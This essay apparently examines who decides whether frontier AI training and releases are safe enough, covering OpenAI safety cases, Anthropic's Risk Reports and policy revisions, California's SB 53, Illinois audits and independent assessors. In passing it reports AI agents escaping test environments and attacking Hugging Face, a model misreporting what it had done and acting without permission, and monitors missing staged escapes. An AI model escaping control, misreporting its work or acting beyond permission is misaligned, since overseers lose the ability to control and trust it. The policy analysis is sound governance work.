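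The documentation has three parts: technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. The technical part, as outlined in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, covers reviews of training data and graders, lessons from earlier runs, tests of the model's behaviour under the worst conditions, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests, with specific thresholds that would block a run. They should also store transcripts of agents' activity where nobody can alter them.

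The operational part includes an account of the remaining risks and written dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people assume that a project has failed and explain how. The investigation part covers root causes, post-mortems and public disclosure afterwards.

OpenAI's proposed guidelines would have several senior managers judge the case, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Each of these managers should be able to veto the run. The managers who own the run would answer for the safety case, including in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to take it seriously but also a reason to make it look good. The guidelines are clear about one default: if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected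 run should pause automatically.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability. Engineers can apply much of what they learned about wings from earlier aircraft, whereas another month of training may give a model an ability that none of the earlier evidence covered. Thezvi thinks that even the complete list would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about enumerating risks, presumably because a list can only contain what the people writing it thought of. The first row of the biological example has this weakness too, and more testing of the known routes wouldn't fix it.

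The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. By November 18, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before reaching outside users. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

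### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's version of the published argument is the Risk Report. Under version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, the company promises one every three to six months. It covers all models on public release, as well as internal models that could pose significantly greater risks, including any that do fully autonomous research on a large scale. Each report has to set out:

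- which catastrophic threats Anthropic assessed and how it chose them;
- the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, and how well the safeguards work;
- the risk left over from each threat after safeguards, the overall risk, and whether and why the benefits justify it;
- plans for monitoring and reducing the risks;
- changes since the last report, including weakened or altered safeguards, missed safety goals, and decisions to put models to internal use between reports.

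The report must describe the remaining risk in absolute terms. If Anthropic believes the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must also compare itself with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. In most cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the comparison with other companies plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve the report.

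Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". For now, a model counts as highly capable if Anthropic determines that it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. A report counts as significantly redacted if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust finds that readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic could therefore withhold most of its argument about biological weapons from the public without outside review, as long as no model in the report reached the AI research threshold. The company says it will work towards wider review, but calls the practice an experiment because no well-established organisations do this work.

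Anthropic chooses the reviewers in consultation with the board and the trust. They need experience in testing for dangerous abilities, and in particular must understand how such tests can mislead. They also need reasons to be candid, so their revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors must not have a financial stake in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company.

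Reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the trust, with redactions only where the law requires them or Anthropic needs them to protect its legal rights. The policy does not guarantee reviewers access to models or staff, though Anthropic expects to spend some time answering questions. Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the report contains enough information, how rigorous its reasoning is, where they disagree and whether the redactions are justified. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish their concerns, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

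This is a fairly strong right to criticise, but a model's release doesn't depend on the review. Risk Reports follow a calendar and cover models that are already public. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a discussion of how the model changes the analysis, but that discussion doesn't need outside review. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund welcome the reports because they explain the company's decisions, especially on internal models. They also note that the narrow trigger leaves Anthropic "grading its own homework" in the meantime, and that the company no longer promises the "affirmative case" that an earlier version required for models able to automate junior research work.

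### Who decides that an argument is sufficient

Both companies' procedures depend on terms that somebody has to interpret. OpenAI asks at each stage whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". Anthropic's recommendations call for a "strong argument", and the company concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. Critics can fairly object that this again leaves the standard to the judge's discretion. A manager with a launch date to meet can call an argument sufficient as easily as they can call safeguards adequate, and will have more documentation to cite in support of the decision.

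Outsiders can, however, attack a published argument line by line. If a company announces only that its safeguards are adequate, a critic can do little more than disagree. If it publishes the trial with 40 novices in each group, a statistician can show that the result doesn't support the claim, and the company has to produce better evidence or visibly ignore the problem. Separate claims also give outside testers something specific to examine. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, agreed in November to assess four claims about OpenAI's models. One was that training had not encouraged the models to subvert their developers' intentions.

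The reply depends on how much the company publishes, and the company has the best reasons to publish little about biology. A detailed account of how testers defeated the safeguards could help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Publication makes a bad judgement easier to expose, but even very strong public criticism need not change the verdict, because Anthropic's policy doesn't let outside reviewers block a deployment.

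A developer can use its judgement to stop a release even without a published pass mark. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and had pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. But Sam Altman described the decision as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. Commercial interest and caution both favoured cancelling the release, so the case is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that its customers liked.

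### What a condition can fix in advance

The condition can settle much of a safety case before anyone knows the results. It can specify the exact wording of the top claim, the uses it covers and a minimum list of threats. It can define "significant help" as a stated increase in novices' success and require a trial large enough to detect it. Individual sub-claims can have pass marks, like the thresholds for test recognition in OpenAI's guidelines. Some can be yes-or-no requirements, such as the call in OpenAI's November post for frontier training without live internet access. An inspector could check that without judging the model's overall safety.

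The condition also needs to define its terms. Thezvi would count an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. A developer that counted only successful escapes could report no incidents for a model that had tried to escape many times. The condition can also name the reviewers, their access and their deadline, and list the events that reopen the case, such as a more capable version, a change in the safeguards or a new way to bypass them.

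No one can list in advance every doubt a reviewer may raise, or how much weight each will deserve. It also takes judgement to decide whether the sub-claims together establish the top claim. But the condition can require the judge to answer each recorded doubt in writing, and bar the model's release while any doubt that would defeat the top claim remains unanswered.

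## Letting the developer judge itself in public view

An AI company's staff know its models better than anyone outside does. They can test versions that customers will never use, including ones without safety training, and they can read the training data, the logs of internal use and the records of failed experiments. If an engineer changes the model, they can repeat a test the same afternoon. An outside judge would have to learn much of this from the company first, and each additional person who learns how testers got past a biology filter could leak it.

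A developer that judges itself has an obvious reason to be lenient. Supporters of self-judgement rely on disclosure to counter this. If the developer publishes its criteria, evidence and verdicts, researchers can look for mistakes, journalists can compare its promises with its conduct, and courts can penalise false statements.

Disclosure has already revealed some unflattering facts. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had finished a round of tests three days late and replaced some test tasks without updating the policy. Some of its tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and one set was not designed around the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk.

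These shortfalls were easy to identify partly because the first version set specific numbers, such as a three-month testing interval and a sixfold margin. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, because frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests, and dropped the fixed margin, because nobody could yet calculate it with confidence. But if a company can rewrite a rule after breaking it, it can avoid the next breach without changing its conduct.

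### SB 53 and "trust but verify"

California has written a version of this approach into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. As enacted, the law works in six steps:

1. The developer publishes a safety framework. It must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its weights and manages the risks of internal use. The developer chooses the thresholds itself.
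2. The developer follows the framework. Breaking its own published promises is a violation of the law.
3. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.
4. When it releases a new frontier model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments and of any part that outsiders played in them. It also sends the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
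5. It reports critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.
6. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

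California therefore enforces conditions written by the developer. The state can punish a company for breaking the company's own framework, but it doesn't decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this division of work in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They write that AI changes so quickly that an early law may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 addresses this dilemma by requiring companies to produce evidence that can inform later laws. It lets them design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise, and it gives government bodies a role in verifying the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

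The "verify" half is still weak, and the Carnegie report acknowledges much of this. California needs stronger ways to evaluate models, and it needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The law's definitions are part of the reporting problem. As enacted, the law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that escaped and hacked another company might not qualify under that clause, although another clause covers some models that deceive their developers to get around controls. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

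The penalty gives a large company little financial reason to comply. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The maximum fine for one violation is about 0.001% of that. Bad publicity could cost a listed company far more, but only if outsiders can tell that it broke its promises.

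This gives developers a reason to write vaguely. A company that tests after four months commits a violation if it promised to test every three months, but probably not if it promised to test "at suitable intervals". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) add in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the law leaves unclear what counts as violating a framework. The Carnegie report identifies how detailed the frameworks should be as one of the choices still open for California.

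A company may also keep its best-known promises outside the document that the state enforces. Anthropic handles SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance framework, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically break the framework it files under the law.

### Who decides inside Anthropic and OpenAI

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make most of the decisions. The officer proposes changes to the rules, interprets them, approves releases under them and receives complaints that somebody has broken them, jobs that a legal system would normally give to different people. However, staff can complain to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer, and a board member receives complaints about the officer's own conduct. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether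 its decisions were right.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of a decision without voting on it. Under version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, the two executives had to inform both bodies before a deployment. Under version 3.0, they share their decisions promptly after approving a Risk Report. The trust has more power over who sits on the board than over any particular release. NPR reports that it can appoint four of the seven directors, while the founders effectively control the other three seats. But all seven co-founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this provision to neutralise the trust in a dispute over delaying a model.

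Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leaders then decide, and the board can reverse their decision. This gives the board a clearer veto than Anthropic's policy gives its board in an ordinary case. To use it, directors still have to object to a decision that management has already made, using evidence that management's own staff assembled.

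### How Anthropic's criteria changed

Anthropic keeps the old versions of its policy online with notes on what changed, so outsiders can follow a criterion from one version to the next. The table shows, version by version, Anthropic's pledge to hold back a model that lacks adequate safeguards and the exception it made for competition. Williams and Freund traced the wording of the early exceptions.

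| Version | In force from | The pledge | The exception for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | To pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | A rival that "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
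| 2.1 | March 2025 | To "keep risks below acceptable levels" | The change log records no change |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | The same words as in 2.1 | The change log records no change |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | On its recommendations for the industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Promises to delay now depend on what rivals are doing |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | It "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too | As in 3.0 |

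Under the older pledge, in version 2.2, Anthropic would withdraw a model from use if it could not meet the required standard or find an equally good temporary measure. If the problem was security, it would delete the model's weights instead. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to rarely need the harshest of these measures, but an employee or journalist could have checked whether it had taken them.

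Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both limited to "highly capable" models, which could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when pressure to release would be greatest. Anthropic also concedes that it will often be unable to tell which situation it is in, because rivals keep their unreleased models secret.

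In version 3.1, five weeks later, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which created no new obligation. The "strongly consider" wording in version 3.4 makes Anthropic's attitude clearer but leaves the decision entirely to the company.

#### From threshold to checkpoint

Anthropic also changed the thresholds. The first version included one for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running without human help. Reaching it would automatically have required stronger safeguards. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint", which called for more testing and faster preparation instead. It said that it had set the original threshold when it understood the threat poorly, and that replication at that level didn't justify the next set of safeguards, known as ASL-3.

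By version 2.2, the checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Once a model reached it, Anthropic would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard. Autonomous replication is not one of the four capability thresholds in version 3.0. Each change may have been reasonable, but together they removed a condition that would once have applied automatically.

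The threshold for automated AI research has changed even more often. In version 2.2, the lower threshold was a model that could fully replace an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, the company had to develop an affirmative case explaining how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own aims. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold and kept only the higher one, which requires a model to compress two years of AI progress into one.

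Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. But the company abolished the threshold just as it was becoming unable to show clearly that its models were below it.

Anthropic has refined the higher threshold twice since. Version 3.1 specifies that the doubling must be in AI's overall progress, not in researchers' productivity. In version 3.4, Anthropic considered a case in which progress is steady or slowing but would have been far slower without AI's help. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue. That choice is defensible if the threshold is meant to forecast runaway progress, but it means that AI could take over most of Anthropic's research without crossing the threshold, as long as other obstacles kept the overall pace from rising dramatically.

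Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes since the last report, including revised thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Readers comparing one Risk Report with the next have to allow for these changes. The report also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the company's misalignment assessment.

#### Changes close to a release

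Anthropic twice changed its safeguards or thresholds shortly before an important launch. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. It narrowed the range of employees and contractors that the ASL-3 security standard had to protect the model's weights from. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. The new version excluded anyone who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen because someone found a way around the safeguards than because one of a few employees stole the weights.

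Version 3.3 followed the same pattern a year later. It took effect on May 26, 2026, two weeks before the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

The timing proves little by itself. If a company releases a major model every ten weeks, a revision on a random date has a one-in-five chance of falling in the two weeks before a launch. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, so one or two such coincidences would be expected. The May 2025 change is harder to attribute to chance because it narrowed a standard that Anthropic was about to apply for the first time. A rule that froze the criteria in the weeks before a launch would remove the suspicion, but it would sometimes mean judging a model by a standard the company already believed was wrong.

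Some revisions made the policy stricter. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the choice of reviewers needs its approval. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose, in general terms, when it removes material from a public report. But the same version reduced internal scrutiny. Anthropic had promised to share the complete reports with all staff who hold regular clearance, and it now guarantees this for only 200 employees, under 4% of the 5,300 it had in November. Objections from staff were one of the policy's protections against excessive redaction. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

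### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which dropped the old "medium" limit on risk scores, also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

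These conditions are stricter than an unconditional right to match the least careful competitor, and outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI had made the public acknowledgement. But OpenAI judges whether it has met the other conditions, and "meaningfully" is hard to define. Two companies with such clauses could also lower their standards in turn, each citing the other as justification. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure risk relative to one another, standards across the industry can weaken over time.

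In August 2026, the month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. Rewriting rules after a failure can improve them, because the failure provides evidence that wasn't available when the old rules were written. But it also means that the company whose controls failed will choose the standard for judging its next model.

### When the criteria changed what companies did

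The criteria can affect what a developer does even if they are frequently revised. The clearest evidence is Anthropic's adoption of the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model could give serious help with biological weapons, but it could no longer confidently rule this out. Version 2.2 of its policy required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it, so Anthropic had to add the safeguards.

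Meeting the standard required filters to catch dangerous requests, continuing attempts to defeat them, and tighter security around the model weights. Anthropic expected 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security and related tasks. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of version 3.0, later emphasised how much effort ASL-3 had taken. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is highly critical but credits Anthropic with putting the safeguards in place. They remain in force, and Anthropic has promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do.

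But Anthropic still decided whether its work was good enough. The safeguards had to make it "highly unlikely" that realistic attackers could consistently get dangerous help, and according to a footnote in version 2.2, the policy deliberately sets no pass mark for this. Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard eight days earlier. The episode is therefore good evidence that a threshold can force a developer to spend money and effort on protection, but weaker evidence that the developer will hold itself to a demanding standard.

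OpenAI's criteria had a similar effect in September 2026, when the company named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities and released a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. A company that wanted only to avoid trouble could have argued for a lower rating. But declaring a Critical rating isn't purely against the company's interest, because it also signals to customers and investors that the model is exceptionally capable.

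Neither threshold stopped a release altogether, and no published threshold required the firmest refusals to release a model. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn because of its behaviour. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

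Anthropic took that step nine months after giving up its general pledge to pause, so a company can hold back its products without a binding promise. But it can also reverse a voluntary pause whenever it chooses. A pause on general release still allows internal use, where some of the most serious risks arise.

Anthropic's criteria may also have taken effect in a more recent case. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish report produced with AI, relays a Financial Times story that Anthropic had activated part of its policy shortly before its stock market listing. This second-hand account is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, Anthropic acted on a criterion at a commercially awkward time.

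Anthropic now publishes safety goals, which give it another way to hold itself to account. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways round its biological and chemical filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such workarounds. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September. The goal is fairly checkable because it includes a comparison and a deadline, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

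### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, tried to measure how much these documents commit companies to. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they based on practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern their own decisions. The researchers gave supporting quotations and reasons for every score so that others could check their judgements.

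Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could do much better without inventing anything new. The gap was widest in governance, where the best existing practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. In risk analysis the figures were 39% and 17%, perhaps because the methods are less developed.

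Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and some had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may work better for helping companies improve their own practices than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

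The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, so a careful company with a short framework would score badly and a careless one could score well by copying its competitors' best paragraphs. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their benchmark comes largely from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos is also an author of the study, so companies may dispute what a perfect score should require. The study, from December 2025, predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Still, it is hard to predict a company's decision from a framework that only promises to "consider" a pause, however generously the framework is scored.

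### Is an honest revision better than a promise the company won't keep?

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, but they came to defend Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge. They thought Anthropic had three options if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind its competitors. It could keep the pledge and rely on the exception for rivals, which would give it an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why, and add other measures such as Risk Reports. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

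Anthropic argues that a developer that stops alone may make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Williams and Freund agree that this problem is real. They also report a second argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Milder consequences should make the company more willing to reach an unfavourable verdict, but they also mean that the verdict has less effect on what the company does.

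Critics object that the pledge was supposed to matter most when it became hard to keep. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* says that under the new policy, Anthropic will not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released one as good or better. Thezvi thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, which will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another's commitments. In a second post, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The old pledge already had exceptions, which partly answers the critics, but Williams and Freund note that many people had thought it was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

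The two sides are judging different things. The revised policy is more useful for predicting what Anthropic will do, because it describes the company's intentions more accurately, but it gives less assurance that Anthropic would stop at a certain level of danger. The revision also weakens the general case for self-judgement, because Anthropic, the most highly rated company in SaferAI's study, concluded that it couldn't promise to keep to its own safety standard while others ignored theirs.

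Anthropic draws a similar conclusion in the policy, writing that the best way to apply its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Williams and Freund reply that, by this logic, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and later incidents involving its agents. The state accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). No court has yet tested the allegations.

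The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code allows public authorities to end a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms the community at large. The state wants a court order and civil penalties.

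The case may rely on SB 53 even though the caption doesn't cite it. Section 17200 covers "unlawful" practices, so a plaintiff can use violations of other statutes to prove a claim. The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. But an internal policy isn't necessarily part of that framework, so to rely on SB 53 the state would have to show that OpenAI broke a promise the law covers.

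Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI told the public. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI misleadingly claimed to monitor its models robustly and to test them in secure environments, under strict control and constant oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had got out of their test environment, and that it kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient.

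According to the complaint, OpenAI says it did not learn it had lost control until days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. This might help OpenAI against a charge that it knowingly concealed an attack in progress, but would help less in defending a claim of constant oversight.

The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. He writes that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In response to subpoenas, it allegedly supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. If that is accurate, California could not get the records it needed to check OpenAI's claims even with subpoenas, and a researcher relying on voluntary disclosure would have had less information.

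## Giving the verdict to independent assessors

Independent assessors are outside organisations that test a model or check a developer's safety practices. Their main attraction is that a company may show records to a specialist who agrees to keep them confidential, even if it would resist a subpoena for the same records. For example, a developer can't safely publish how its testers got past a biology filter, but an assessor can read the testers' account, repeat the attack and tell the public whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion.

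Assessors may also build expertise faster than a government agency, since they aren't bound by public-sector pay scales and some already do this work. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these included tests of scheming, hacking and planning laboratory work. An assessor that works with several developers can compare them. One company's staff may know that their monitor misses a tenth of staged attacks, but not how many a rival's monitor misses.

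Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access to internal models, data and staff. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing holds regardless of who does the evaluating.

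However, few people can do this work, and they may get little time for it. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

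### The powers to look, publish and block

"Independent assessment" can mean any of three powers. The power to look is access to the models, records and people an assessor needs to form a view. The power to publish is the right to tell outsiders what the assessor found, even if the developer dislikes it. The power to block means the developer can't release or use the model without the assessor's agreement.

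A company can truthfully announce "independent assessment" whether the assessor can only inspect, can also publish, or can block deployment. Suppose the assessor finds that the company's monitor misses half of all staged escapes. If the assessor can only inspect, the company learns of the problem and may do nothing. If the assessor can also publish, customers, journalists and regulators learn of it too. The company has to delay deployment only if the assessor can block it.

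| Scheme | Look | Publish | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Yes, as far as the audit reasonably requires | The developer must publish a redacted report | No |
| White House Accord | Yes, to assess whether safety controls work | A committee of the developer's board oversees the findings | No |
| OpenAI's four pilots | Yes, within an agreed scope | Yes, with restrictions | No |
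| Anthropic's Risk Report reviews | The report, with no guaranteed access to models or staff | Yes, except for confidential information | No |

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Under its law, SB 315, the requirement applies to frontier model developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

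The developer picks the auditor and pays for the work. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that neither side may have a financial interest in the other and that payment can't depend on the result. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, adds that the fee is the only financial tie allowed. These rules bar auditors from owning shares in their clients, but auditors can still hope to be rehired the next year.

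The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards come from financial auditing, where they govern how an auditor plans the work, gathers evidence and reports. They don't limit how often a safeguard may fail, and any such limit comes from the developer's own safety framework.

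Even so, the audit would fill a gap in California's approach. California can penalise a company for breaking its published framework, but outsiders may never find out that it did. An auditor with access to internal records could discover, for instance, that staff had skipped a promised round of tests. The developer must then publish the audit report, though Illinois Senate Democrats say it may be redacted. An unfavourable report would presumably give the state evidence for enforcement, but it wouldn't automatically stop a release. The timing would make that difficult anyway, since a company that releases a major model every ten weeks would release about five between annual audits.

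Legislators and industry lobbyists questioned the audits while the bill was before the legislature. CNHI, a newspaper group, reports that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, saw nothing in an early version that would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Amendments then clarified who could carry out the audits, and the enacted law requires technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Ninia Linero of TechNet, an industry association, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about compliance.

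How far Linero is right depends largely on how precisely developers word their frameworks. Developers have a reason to word them vaguely, as they do under California's SB 53, and one with a vague framework can then complain that the audit is subjective.

### California's bills

California had no comparable duty when Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compared the state laws in July. Two bills introduced there in 2025 approached the problem differently. One, AB 1405, would have required people who audit AI systems under state law to enrol with a state agency, and would have let the public report their misconduct. This would have made it harder for Curran's neighbour to set up as an auditor, but the bill would not have required developers to hire one.

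SB 813, as first drafted, would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have chosen whether to seek a certificate and which body to approach. Each body would have applied its own plan for assessing and reducing risk, approved by the attorney general. A certificate would have helped the developer defend itself in lawsuits over injury or property damage. A developer that was denied a certificate could still have released its model, but without that legal protection.

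This design gives the assessor more influence than an auditor in Illinois has, because the certificate is worth money. It also encourages developers to look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers to compete for their business. The state would have needed to watch the certifiers closely to prevent this. The licensed verification organisations that California officials proposed in November 2026 would face a similar temptation if developers could choose among them. But they would have to give the state their unredacted findings, which would make leniency easier to detect.

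### The White House Accord
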